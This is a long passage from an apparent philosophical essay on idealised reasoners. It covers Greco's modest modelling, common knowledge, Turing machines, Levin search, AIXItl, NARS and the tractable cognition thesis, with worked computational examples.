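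This answers the first two complaints, but the charge of pointlessness is harder to answer. The economist Amartya Sen remarked, about ideals in politics, that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of the epistemic ranking is free of convention. She discusses a character called Fictional Lagrange, who reads the axioms of arithmetic and infers the four-square theorem with no steps in between. His inference can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, so an ideal epistemologist permits it, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on work by Sinan Dogramaci, Carr explains that people depend on one another's testimony and so need to share a small set of rules that others can follow. Many such sets would work equally well, so the choice between them is a convention. Here human limits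 make the ordinary standard stricter than the ideal one, since it forbids a perfectly reliable inference.

She finds the list of fixed facts just as arbitrary. People excuse a limited memory but not an inflated opinion of one's own driving, although both are common. In ethics, what someone ought to do depends on what they can do, so Jeff Bezos may have to give away $123 billion though nobody else does. People ordinarily make no such allowance for a conspiracy theorist's mental habits when they judge what he believes.

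Carr makes a good case that our everyday standards are partly conventional. But this doesn't show that the ideal explains much about those standards, and she accepts that moving closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. In effect, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) applies the survival test to norms instead of predictions. It argues against Carr that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts.

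### Advice for people who cannot do the sums

Christensen also gave a case in which the ideal is bad advice. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes his argument that even someone who has never made a mistake balancing her chequebook cannot rationally be certain that she has not made one this time. Similarly, if one in a hundred of a mathematician's proofs has led her to a false conclusion, 99 per cent confidence in the latest one seems about right. The laws of probability require 100 per cent confidence if the theorem is true and zero if it is false. She departs from them because she has taken account of her own fallibility, which an omniscient believer never has to do.

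Christopher Cherniak, who gave the example of checking 140 beliefs for consistency, called the situation of limited thinkers the "finitary predicament". In *Minimal Rationality* (1986) he proposed a weaker condition. To count as having beliefs at all, an agent must make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to her and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise, but she need not make or remove them all. How much we can expect of her depends on which inferences are feasible for a mind like hers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, norms then depend on psychology. If experiments showed that people could not check even twelve beliefs at once, consistency among twelve might not be a requirement of reason.

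In the same year, Gilbert Harman argued that finite beings cannot make extensive use of probabilities because doing so is too complicated. A full set of probabilities for n yes-or-no questions contains 2^n − 1 independent numbers. Ten questions take 1,023 numbers and forty take about 1.1 trillion, any of which may change when the agent learns something. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and nobody expects to.

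Harman took human beliefs to be all-or-nothing. If he was right, Greco observes, an ideal for degrees of belief offers guidance for a starting point that people don't have. Christensen can reply that people do have degrees of belief, though untidy ones. This part of the dispute is about what human minds contain, so reflecting on ideals won't settle it.

Greco grants that nobody could manage probabilities for everything, but denies that plain beliefs avoid the difficulty. He uses Daniel Dennett's story of a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving useless facts, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Neither robot used probabilities.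 Greco concludes that every limited thinker must first pick out a manageable problem, which Savage called a small world, and may then use probabilities inside it. A poker player can assign probabilities to the cards in an ordinary pack and ignore the chance that her opponent is holding a countess of clovers.

By ignoring that chance, she breaks a rule that many Bayesians accept, known as regularity. It forbids giving any coherent possibility a probability of zero, since no later evidence could then raise it. Nobody could follow this rule, because there are far too many coherent possibilities to keep track of. Greco thinks the poker player can still show open-mindedness by being ready to set up a new problem when a strange card turns up.

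He admits that nobody has a good account of how people choose their small worlds, or when they should change them. This gap may be tolerable in a theory of poker, but it is much larger in a theory of intelligence, because choosing what to think about was the task Dennett's robots could not do.

### Modest modelling

Greco (2023), in *Idealization in epistemology*, generalises this attitude to his whole field. He contrasts ambitious modellers, who hope for a single, fully accurate theory of belief and knowledge, with modest modellers, who are content with a collection of partial, somewhat inaccurate models and do not expect them ever to merge. Greco suspects that philosophers have taken too much of their ambition from fundamental physics, and points to economics as a field that does without a unified theory.

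Greco uses Michael Titelbaum's distinction between a framework, which is a recipe for building models of a certain kind, and a model, which is one product of that recipe. Probability theory is a framework, and the poker player's list of possible hands is part of a model. Greco's modest modeller uses judgement to choose both. She has no master framework for deciding which framework suits which job, and two models from the same framework may be impossible to combine.

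A model's purpose is easy to misjudge because "ideal" has two meanings. *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology* (Roussos, 2024) distinguishes the perfectly rational agent, a standard to live up to, from the simplified agent, a convenient distortion. The same assumption can serve either purpose. Savage assumed that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Philosophers read this as a demand of reason, while psychologists and economists who test decision theory read it as a simplification. *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* (Yap, 2014) treats the all-knowing agents of formal logic as descriptive models like those in science. If they are read this way, they need no defence as ideals, but we must be able to learn something about real knowers from them.

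### When a more realistic mind is more complicated

Greco collects cases in which weakening a false assumption does not help. The standard Bayesian rule assumes that an agent becomes certain of whatever she learns. Richard Jeffrey devised a weaker rule that allows for doubt, so a glance at a sock in a dim room might make her only 90 per cent confident that it is red. If she then notices that the lamp has a red bulb, her confidence ought to fall, but under Jeffrey's rule it may not. Before she looked, she treated the colours of the sock and the bulb as unrelated. The rule changes her confidence in the sock's colour but does not change her probabilities conditional on that colour, so the two remain unrelated and learning about the bulb leaves her at 90 per cent. She still behaves as if she were certain that the light was good. Greco advises including the bulb in the model when the problem involves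 one, and not expecting a single model to handle every variation.

Greco's most surprising case concerns common knowledge, which economists, linguists and philosophers use to explain how people coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but may think nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some theorists stop after a fixed number of levels, because endless levels seem too much for a finite mind. But Thorstad, in a review of *Idealization in epistemology*, credits Greco with showing that, on at least one common measure of complexity, this cut-off makes the agent's state of mind more complex.

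Counting possible worlds gives a feel for how this can happen. Take a class of two, Ann and Bob. If it is common knowledge that the instructor is late, the model needs only one world, because neither student considers any other possible. Now let the knowledge stop at two levels, so that both know he is late and both know that both know, but it goes no further. The model then needs at least four worlds:

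| World | Instructor | Who cannot rule out the next world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | late | Ann |
| 2 | late | Bob |
| 3 | late | Ann |
| 4 | on time | |

In world 1, Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows, because the chain of doubts leads to world 4. A model in which this knowledge stops after k levels must have at least k + 2 worlds, so a cut-off at ten levels requires at least twelve.

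A model with fewer worlds may still describe a state that no one can reach. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people may never have common knowledge of anything. In his example, two people look at a boat with a mast three metres tall. For all one of them knows, the mast looks slightly shorter to the other, and for all the other knows, it looks slightly shorter again to the first. If the chain goes on long enough, they lack common knowledge that the mast is even one metre tall, though both can see that it is. Greco rejects this argument, but if Lederman is right, real people are in the complicated state and a modeller has to accept the complication. Greco's case supports the narrower point that limiting an ability in a model does not automatically produce a simpler mind or one that a limited creature would find easier to have.

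### Two quarrels with Greco

Thorstad accepts most of the method but objects to how Greco applies it. Although Greco welcomes many frameworks, he argues that models of degrees of belief can do anything models of plain belief can do, so modellers do not need plain belief. Thorstad thinks the evidence is too mixed to support that conclusion. Many of the best psychological accounts of reasoning still use plain beliefs. The more successful Bayesian accounts often describe people who consult a random sample of their evidence and can therefore contradict themselves, unlike the consistent agents in epistemologists' models.

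Bayesian models also do much better in some areas than in others. They are popular in the study of perception and memory, but have done badly with metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. People monitor their own memory differently from how they monitor other people's. This makes sense if remembering comes with a feeling of confidence, since nobody can feel another person's confidence, but it is puzzling if the same probabilistic calculation produces both judgements. Thorstad would choose between frameworks area by area, on the evidence, which seems closer to the spirit of modest modelling than Greco's own preference.

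His other objection is that Greco drifts from a claim about method to a claim about minds. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The usual explanation is that Lewis's mind was divided into fragments that contradicted one another. Greco prefers to attribute a single consistent set of beliefs to Lewis, chosen according to the modeller's purposes. Greco also holds that modelling people as having coherent degrees of belief is an idealisation, but that this doesn't imply their actual degrees of belief are incoherent.

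Thorstad replies that if there is a fact about what Lewis believed, we should hope for better than two incompatible descriptions of it. He adds that psychologists have documented detailed patterns of inconsistency in human judgement, and that Greco's view can look like a way of denying these discoveries. The view also creates a problem for norms, because nobody can fault a person for incoherence if there is no fact about whether her beliefs cohere. Greco's method does not require the claim that there is no fact about what people believe, just as a navigator can use a flat map in a harbour and a globe for an ocean crossing without doubting that the Earth has a shape. And if minds had no features independent of the modeller's purposes, there would be nothing to check an idealisation against.

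### What a critic has to show

Greco says people can object to a model by pointing to a better one, but that idealisation alone is no objection. Thorstad adds that critics should say what is missing, such as the process of thinking or the resources it uses, and argue in detail that it matters. They should also be open to the reply that including it would not help in the case at hand.

A pluralist can still reject a model. The modeller can always say that it was meant for something else, but once she has named a purpose, the model can fail it. The possible-worlds believer is adequate for working out what students know after an announcement, since nobody in the example has to do any hard logic, but useless for explaining why people want mathematical proofs. The four-square theorem is true in every world the believer considers possible, so a proof of it rules out none of them and she learns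 nothing, whereas the reader in 1700 would have learned a great deal. Describing the worlds in more detail makes no difference, and the model fails the target test for explaining why people want proofs, though it passes for working out what the students know.

We can see this failure without having a better model, although one may exist. Researchers have since designed "logical inductors", which give unproved theorems probabilities that change with further computation. Greco's demand for a rival is reasonable when the complaint is only that a model is inaccurate, because every rival will be inaccurate somewhere too. But the demand is too strict when the false assumption produces the answer. Like a thermometer that reads 20 degrees in every room when we want to find the coldest one, such a model is no use for the question, even if we have no alternative.

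So a critic must show that a conclusion depends on the false assumption and is wrong or empty as a result. Dependence alone is not enough, at least if Batterman is right that physicists must treat a fluid as continuous to explain how droplets break. The conclusion that an omniscient believer is indifferent to proofs meets both conditions. It follows directly from her omniscience, and it is false of the people whose interest in proofs the model was supposed to explain.

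Modellers have obligations too. An economist who wrongly predicts what traders will do cannot rescue the prediction by saying he was describing ideal traders all along. He has replaced a description with a norm, so he must now explain why traders ought to behave that way and which of their limitations he is holding fixed.

A pluralist can accept AIXI as a definition and NARS as a design, and will resist Wang's premise that every model of intelligence must keep the same defining features. But some purposes are more interesting than others. The pluralist has to side with Wang on the question of how a mind decides what to leave unexamined, which Simon's unlimited chess player never faces.

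## What theoretical computer science leaves out and what it keeps

Theoretical computer scientists, who study mathematically what computers can do and how much time and memory they need, reason about an imaginary machine with endless memory, and few people think less of their results for it. A defender of the unlimited agent can cite this as a precedent, but endless memory is a milder assumption than unlimited computation. Computer scientists make several other false assumptions, and most of these matter more to a theory of minds than endless memory does.

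### A tape that never runs out

In 1936, Alan Turing compared a man computing a number to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, now called states. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* quotes the passage. The machine has a tape, which Turing called the analogue of paper, divided into squares that each hold one symbol. It reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes in that square, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

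A very small Turing machine can add one to a number written in binary. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps. Given 111 (seven), it takes four steps and needs a fourth square to write 1000 (eight), so it would fail on a tape of three squares. On an endless tape, the same rules work for every number, and a theorist can discuss the procedure without specifying how much tape is available.

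The endless tape is a false but mild assumption. The machine moves at most one square per step, so after t steps it has visited at most t + 1 squares. At a billion steps a second, it could visit about 3.2 × 10^16 squares in a year, enough to hold about 4,000 terabytes at one binary digit per square. Any computation that ends therefore uses a finite number of squares and would give the same result on a long enough finite tape, so its result passes the survival test exactly.

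AIXI's idealisation cannot be justified in this way, because no computer can finish its sum over programs. A computer's estimates eventually settle on the right action, but Hutter says we can never be sure whether they already have. Aristotle distinguished a potential infinity, a process that can always continue, from an actual infinity, which is complete. A Turing machine needs only a potentially infinite tape, but AIXI needs an actual infinity because it uses the result of a computation that never ends.

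In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang objects that theorists who call a machine finite often mean "as large as needed". A Turing machine has an endless tape, so it never has to erase one thing to make room for another. That is harmless in a theory of what procedures can achieve, but it fails the target test in a theory of how a mind manages its memory.

### Perfect steps, whole classes and fresh starts

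A Turing machine also never makes a mistake, whereas real hardware occasionally does. If each step had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going wrong, a computation of a billion steps would run without error 99.9 per cent of the time, but one of a trillion steps would do so only 37 per cent of the time. Engineers reduce errors through redundancy. For example, if they store three copies of every digit, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and use the majority value, that value will be wrong only about three times in a million. Because extra hardware can make errors so rare, theorists can usually ignore them.

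Theoretical computer science also assumes that someone has fixed the problem in advance. In everyday life, a problem is usually a single case, such as how to get this sofa through that door. Wang points out in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* that a problem in mathematics and computer science is a class of cases, such as putting any list of names in order. A solution is one algorithm that gives the correct output for every case in the class.

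Theorists need a class of cases because any single case is easy in an uninteresting sense. Some very short program prints the billionth digit of π, and for any particular number, there is a program that prints its factors, because the answer can be written into the program. To say that factoring is hard, a theorist has to talk about an algorithm that factors every number.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson explains some failures of logical omniscience by the lack of a fast method. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could name the factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. Aaronson says that people have a fast method for multiplication problems in general, but not for factoring problems.

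He also raises an objection to his own explanation: one question can belong to many classes. An example is whether 432,150 is the product of smaller numbers. People find this question very hard for large numbers in general, but it is trivial for numbers that end in 0, so anyone who notices the last digit can answer at once. Whether the question is hard for a given person depends on which class she recognises it as belonging to. Recognising the class is the step of picking out a manageable problem, which Greco said nobody can explain well. A complexity theorist starts work only after someone has taken that step.

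Theorists also assume that the machine starts every problem in the same state. In what Wang calls the computational mode of problem solving, the machine waits for an input, runs the right algorithm, reports the output and resets itself. If someone asks the same question again, the machine gives the same answer after the same amount of work, whereas people usually answer faster the second time. Without this assumption, the number of steps an algorithm takes on a given input would vary with what the machine had done before.

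### Growth rates and worst cases

Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's running time by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. They seldom give the time in seconds, since that depends on the computer. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school, for example, takes roughly n² steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and theorists generally call such algorithms efficient. They call an algorithm inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially, as 2^n does.

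Aaronson gives several reasons for drawing the line there. Details of the machine, such as whether it has one tape or two, almost never affect which side of the line a problem falls on. If a polynomial-time algorithm uses another one as a subroutine, the combination also runs in polynomial time. Faster hardware also does little to offset exponential growth. If an algorithm takes 2^n steps, handling inputs of size 50 in the time it now takes to handle size 40 requires a computer about a thousand times faster.

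But growth rates are a poor guide to small inputs. The table compares two algorithms on a computer that carries out a billion steps a second.

| Input size n | Time for n^10 steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| 40 | 121 days | 18 minutes |
| 59 | 16 years | 18 years |
| 100 | 3,200 years | 40 trillion years |

The officially inefficient algorithm is faster at every size from 2 to 58, and by the time it falls behind, both are too slow for most purposes. Aaronson accepts that such cases are possible in principle, but says people rarely encounter polynomial algorithms with enormous exponents, or exponential ones whose running time grows extremely slowly. He lists why this is so as an open question.

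Chess is a harder case for Aaronson. Theorists have proved that perfect play on an n by n board takes exponential time. But the ordinary board has a fixed size, so perfect play on it takes a constant number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and a constant counts as polynomial. Aaronson replies that growth rates have explanatory force until someone shows otherwise. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody plays perfectly because it would take on the order of 10^60 steps, and an analysis of growth rates leaves that number out.

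Theorists also usually judge an algorithm by how long it takes on the slowest input of each size. The sorting method quicksort shows how misleading this can be. In its simplest form, it takes the first item on a list, separates the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts each group the same way. For a million names in random order, this takes about 25 million comparisons. If the names are already in order, one of the two groups is always empty, and the method needs about 500 billion comparisons. At one comparison per step, the computer in the table would take a fortieth of a second to sort the first list and more than eight minutes to sort the second.

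A worst-case guarantee has the advantage of holding for every input. An average depends on how often each input occurs, so someone has to know those frequencies, just as the designer of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter had to know when letters would arrive. Theorists also study average cases. Much of that work comes from cryptography, where a code is useless if only a few rare messages are hard to break.

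### What holds for real machines

Impossibility results about Turing machines apply to real computers because a Turing machine can do anything a real computer can. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop, so a laptop with limited memory can't either. Yudkowsky's inference from the infinite computer has the same form, and it is sound here because the problem stays the same when we restore the limits. The theorem only rules out a method that works in every case, so a laptop can still settle many individual cases, for instance by running a program that stops after a minute.

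A proof that a computer can solve a problem may not apply to real computers, because it can ignore how long the computer would take. In a 1956 letter that Aaronson describes, the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could do it by trying every string up to that length. But with an alphabet of two symbols and n at 1,000, there are more than 2^1000 strings, and the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. Gödel wanted to know whether there was a much faster way, and nobody has found one or proved that there is none.

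Impossibility results about growth rates need more care. A proof that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is about very large inputs, and every input anyone will ever encounter may still be easy.

This history gives some support to studying unlimited agents first. In the 1930s Turing and others worked out what machines can compute given any finite amount of time and memory. Until the 1960s, theorists did not systematically study how much of each a problem requires. The earlier results still stand, but most of the problems people cared about turned out to be computable, so those results were little help in determining which problems anyone could solve in practice. Aaronson notes that adding limits on time and memory, which might sound like a minor amendment, led to a theory of a completely different character. If the theory of intelligence develops in the same way, results about unlimited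 agents will be most useful where they show what no agent can do.

### General methods with enormous constants

Two theorems appear to promise a universal problem-solver at a modest price. Both rely on the convention of ignoring constants.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a theorem that every search problem has an algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer than the best possible one, plus a polynomial number of steps. A search problem here is one where anybody can quickly check a proposed answer. Factoring is an example, because it is easy to multiply the proposed factors together. Levin did not indicate how to build such an algorithm, according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011).

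*Universal Search* (2003) explains the method, which lists all possible programs and gives half of the computing time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. It checks everything they print and stops when one of them produces a correct answer. In the version now called Levin search, each program gets a share of 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits. AIXI uses the same numbers as degrees of belief. Levin recalls adapting an idea that Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had used to measure complexity, which explains the resemblance.

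If some program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the steps needed to check the solution, Levin search solves it in at most 2^l × T steps. The factor 2^l does not depend on the input, so a theorist can treat it as a constant. For a program that takes a millisecond, the bound is about 17 minutes if the program is 20 bits long, and about 36,000 years if it is 50 bits long, which is roughly six typed characters.

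Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, got rid of this factor. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

1. One process, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for any that show that some program p always gives the same output as the original and never takes longer than a stated time t_p(x) on input x.
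2. Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
3. The last, with 80 per cent, runs that program for 1 step, then starts again and runs the current best program for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until one of them finishes.

Hutter proved that, for every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

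where c and d depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the doubling. If the program needs T steps, the last run is less than 2T steps long and all the runs together take less than 4T. They get four fifths of the time, so the total is less than 5T.

The usual method of multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and nobody knows whether there is a method that takes only about n² log n. If there is one, and it can be proved to work within that time, the theorem implies that Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on sufficiently large tables, even though nobody has discovered it.

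The constant c determines how large "sufficiently large" is. It includes the time needed to find the proof, which doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. If the fast program takes n² steps, c accounts for most of the running time until n is around 10^150, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Hutter himself calls the constants tremendous and warns that the usual notation for growth rates would treat 10^42 in the same way as 1.

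He used a similar construction to make AIXItl, a time-bounded version of AIXI that a computer could run. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will collect. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. If one program estimates 0.6 for turning left and another estimates 0.8 for turning right, AIXItl turns right, even if a program it discarded for lack of a proof would have estimated 0.9.

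By its own standard, which compares these claims, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits whose claims have a short enough proof of validity. But it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters, and each program may run for one second, a single action takes about 4 × 10^22 years. The proof search that comes first typically takes even longer. Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large. He also notes that AIXItl can miss a program that acts well but cannot output a justification for its actions, or one whose claims are valid but have no short proof.

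Researchers have had some practical success with Levin search. They can shorten the search by giving short codes to instructions that suit the task, but this supplies part of the solution in advance. In their general form, these methods are good evidence about how running time grows with the size of a problem, but poor evidence about agents, because the constant factor in the running time is too large for an agent that has to act within a minute.

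### Does computer science assume sufficiency?

Wang thinks the whole field has this weakness. He argues that computer scientists assume sufficient knowledge and resources from the start, because they look for an algorithm that always gives the correct output in an acceptable time. If they can't find one, they usually replace the problem with an easier one, for example by accepting a good answer instead of the best.

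Wang uses this to explain a common complaint among AI researchers, that people stop regarding a problem as a test of intelligence as soon as a machine solves it. He thinks people are right to do so, because the programmers used their own intelligence to find the algorithm and the machine only carries it out.

Wang's reasoning system, NARS, runs on an ordinary computer, but he claims that only some of what it does is computation. Whether he counts its activity as computation depends on the scale at which one looks.

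| Scale | What goes in | What comes out | Computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of inference | The current memory | The adjusted memory | Yes |
| One task | A question | One answer, several or none | No |
| A whole life | Everything users ever enter | Everything NARS ever reports | Yes |

A sorting program computes on all three scales. According to Wang, NARS does not compute on the scale of a task, because it has no fixed state in which it starts or finishes a question, and its answers depend on what it was doing before.

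The physicist Roger Penrose argued that when a fixed procedure governs how an algorithm changes, the two together make a single algorithm. Wang replies that an algorithm must be for a particular problem. A learning program follows a fixed algorithm for learning but has no fixed algorithm for answering a given question, so it may give a poor answer today and a better one next week.

Both have a point, because they are describing different inputs. If the input is the question alone, NARS does not compute the answer, since the question does not determine it. If the input also includes the contents of memory and whatever arrives in the meantime, NARS does compute it. Wang's distinction is useful for describing a system, but it doesn't free NARS from Turing's results. NARS could not, over its lifetime, correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. Wang does not claim otherwise, and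 says that he uses "problem" and "solution" in a different sense.

### Algorithms that drop some of the assumptions

Computer scientists have also dropped several of these assumptions. One result is the anytime algorithm, a term associated with work by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy in 1988. An example is the ancient method of finding the square root of 2, which starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. The user can stop whenever the answer is good enough, so the input no longer determines the running time and no answer has to be final.

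Even a problem that no algorithm can solve may have a procedure of this kind. To find out whether a program will ever stop, the procedure reports "no" immediately, runs the program, and changes the report to "yes" if the program stops. The last report is always correct, but someone who has heard only "no" can never be sure that it is the last.

A program that controls several anytime algorithms can divide time among them according to how much it expects each one's results to improve. Wang objects that these expectations may be wrong when most of the relevant information arrives during the work, so NARS changes the shares of time after every step. The two approaches differ in how much they plan beforehand, but both ration time while the work is going on.

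Online algorithms have to act before receiving the whole input. In the textbook example, a skier can rent skis for $10 a day or buy them for $100, but does not know how many days she will ski. If she plans to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, she will pay at most $190 in cases where someone who knew the future would have paid $100. If she stops skiing before the tenth day, she pays no more than that person would. This guarantee requires no probabilities, so the analysis allows for real ignorance of the future. Theorists have used the same approach to study which item to discard from a full memory when future requests are unknown, a choice that never arises for a Turing machine because its tape is unlimited. But they have usually assumed that working out the decision takes no time.

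Models of interactive programs drop the assumption that each computation starts with a blank memory. Hutter models both the agent and its environment as Turing machines that exchange symbols throughout the agent's lifetime and keep their working memory from one cycle to the next. He doubts that any AI system of practical interest starts from nothing in every cycle. Schmidhuber designed a version of Levin search, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, that works through a sequence of tasks and reuses earlier solutions where it can.

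Wang is therefore right about the standard model but wrong if he means that the field cannot study shortage. His complaint that each method deals with only part of the shortage still applies, because the skier knows what kind of decision she faces and the square-root method only has to compute square roots. But the definition of a Turing machine does not rule out a theory that gives up all the assumptions at once.

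### Cost as a measure and cost as a circumstance

A complexity theorist uses time and memory to measure how hard a problem is, while someone who models a mind studies an agent whose situation includes a shortage of both.

Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip to 15 addresses. There are about 650 billion possible routes, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 11 minutes. With 20 addresses, it would need nearly 39 years. To a theorist, these figures show how quickly the number of steps needed to check every route grows as addresses are added. The theorist counts the steps from outside the algorithm, and the count doesn't affect which route the algorithm finds.

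While the courier spends 11 minutes planning, the parcels stay in the van. One customer may go out at noon, and another order may come in. She may do better to drive to the nearest address now and plan the rest of the trip at the traffic lights. A model of the courier therefore has to include how her thinking affects what she can still do. An analysis of the route problem can leave this out, because the routes are the same length however long she thinks.

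Turing's endless tape is a weak precedent for an agent with unlimited computation. Theorists can measure how long a procedure takes by counting a Turing machine's steps, but AIXI is incomputable, so it has no finite number of steps to count. AIXItl, its computable variant, does take a finite number of steps, but in Hutter's model the environment waits for each action, so the agent loses no reward by taking 10^22 years to choose one.

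## Whether complexity theory can rule out models of mind

Some cognitive scientists treat the resources a computation needs as evidence about minds. If a model implies that shoppers do a calculation that would take centuries, but real shoppers decide within a minute, the model must be wrong somewhere. The philosopher Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that only functions computable in polynomial time can describe what human minds do. In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij set out a more general version, the tractable cognition thesis. It holds that only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems, because these systems have limited space and time.

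### A pizza with thirty toppings

Van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognition and Intractability*, introduce the thesis with a customer who can put any combination of toppings on a pizza. If we model her as picking the combination she would like best, and put no restriction on how she values combinations, she can't infer the value of one from the value of another. She therefore has to consider them all to be sure of finding the best. Thirty toppings allow 2^30 combinations, just over a billion, which would take her about four months at 100 combinations a second. With 40 toppings, it would take about 350 years.

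A modeller might reply that the brain has a faster method. David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. A cash register, for example, computes sums, and may do so in decimal or in binary. Many models of the mind specify only what it computes, so a proof that every method is slow counts against them, but the slowness of one particular method does not.

Describing the customer's tastes differently can make the best pizza easy to find. If a pizza's value were the sum of the values of its toppings, she could go down the menu once and accept everything she likes, which takes less than half a second for 40 toppings. But she might then get pineapple and olives together, which she may hate even if she likes each alone. Letting pairs of toppings clash makes the model more realistic, but finding the best pizza becomes NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast for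 every menu and every set of tastes.

### From growth rates to a brain

The argument against an intractable model has three premises:

1. According to the model, people compute a certain function for every input of a certain kind.
2. People have only a brain's resources and a realistic amount of time.
3. No method can compute that function for every such input with those resources in that time.

If all three are true, the model is wrong as it stands. But an NP-hardness proof does not establish the third premise, because it shows only that no method runs in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost all theorists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, a result about growth rates may not matter for a finite brain. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial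 Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) discusses this objection.

Whether growth rates can rule out a model of the brain depends on the size of the problem and the speed assumed. With five toppings, trying every combination takes a third of a second at the assumed speed, so a customer who sees only short menus could be doing that. The assumed speed may also be far too low. Aaronson puts the number of neurons in the brain at about 10^11. If each of them could check 100 combinations a second, the brain could try every combination of 40 toppings in a tenth of a second, but 100 toppings would still take four billion years. The argument is therefore very strong for 100 toppings, but for 40 it depends on what one assumes about neurons.

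Polynomial time does not guarantee feasibility either, and Aaronson doubts that people can efficiently solve every problem in P. For example, testing whether a number is prime is in P, but the method relies on sophisticated mathematics, and a person would need pencil and paper to carry it out.

### Bayesian reasoning as a logical puzzle

Bayesian models are the standard test case for the thesis. Psychologists have used them to explain vision, language learning and how people work out each other's intentions. Many use a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, together with the probabilities for each variable. Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard by showing that a network can encode a logical puzzle.

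Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem each toss a coin to decide whether to come to a party. The host has three conditions: Ann or Bob must come, Ann must not come without Cem, and Bob and Cem must not both come. The network has a variable for each guest, one for each condition, and one for whether all the conditions hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists meet all three conditions (Ann with Cem, or Bob alone), so the probability that all the conditions hold is 1/4.

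With more guests and conditions, this probability is above zero exactly when an acceptable list exists. If each condition may mention three guests, deciding whether such a list exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method that quickly calculated the probability in every network would therefore show that P = NP.

### Why "the mind only approximates" is not enough

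Modellers often reply that the mind doesn't need exact probabilities. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating them to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. The party shows why even a crude guarantee would be too powerful. Suppose a method can estimate any probability in the network with an error of less than one half, and the host uses it to draw up a list:

1. He asks how likely Ann is to come, given that all the conditions hold. The true answer is 1/2, so the method might say 0.9. An estimate of at least one half means that the true probability is above zero, so some acceptable list includes her. He writes her down.
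2. He asks about Bob, given that Ann is coming and the conditions hold. The true answer is 0, so the estimate is below one half. That means some acceptable list with Ann leaves Bob out, and the host does the same.
3. He asks about Cem in the same way. The true answer is 1, so the estimate is above one half and Cem goes on the list.

Asking one question per guest produces a complete list, which the host can quickly check. If the check fails, no acceptable list exists. A fast method with even this weak guarantee would therefore solve every such puzzle.

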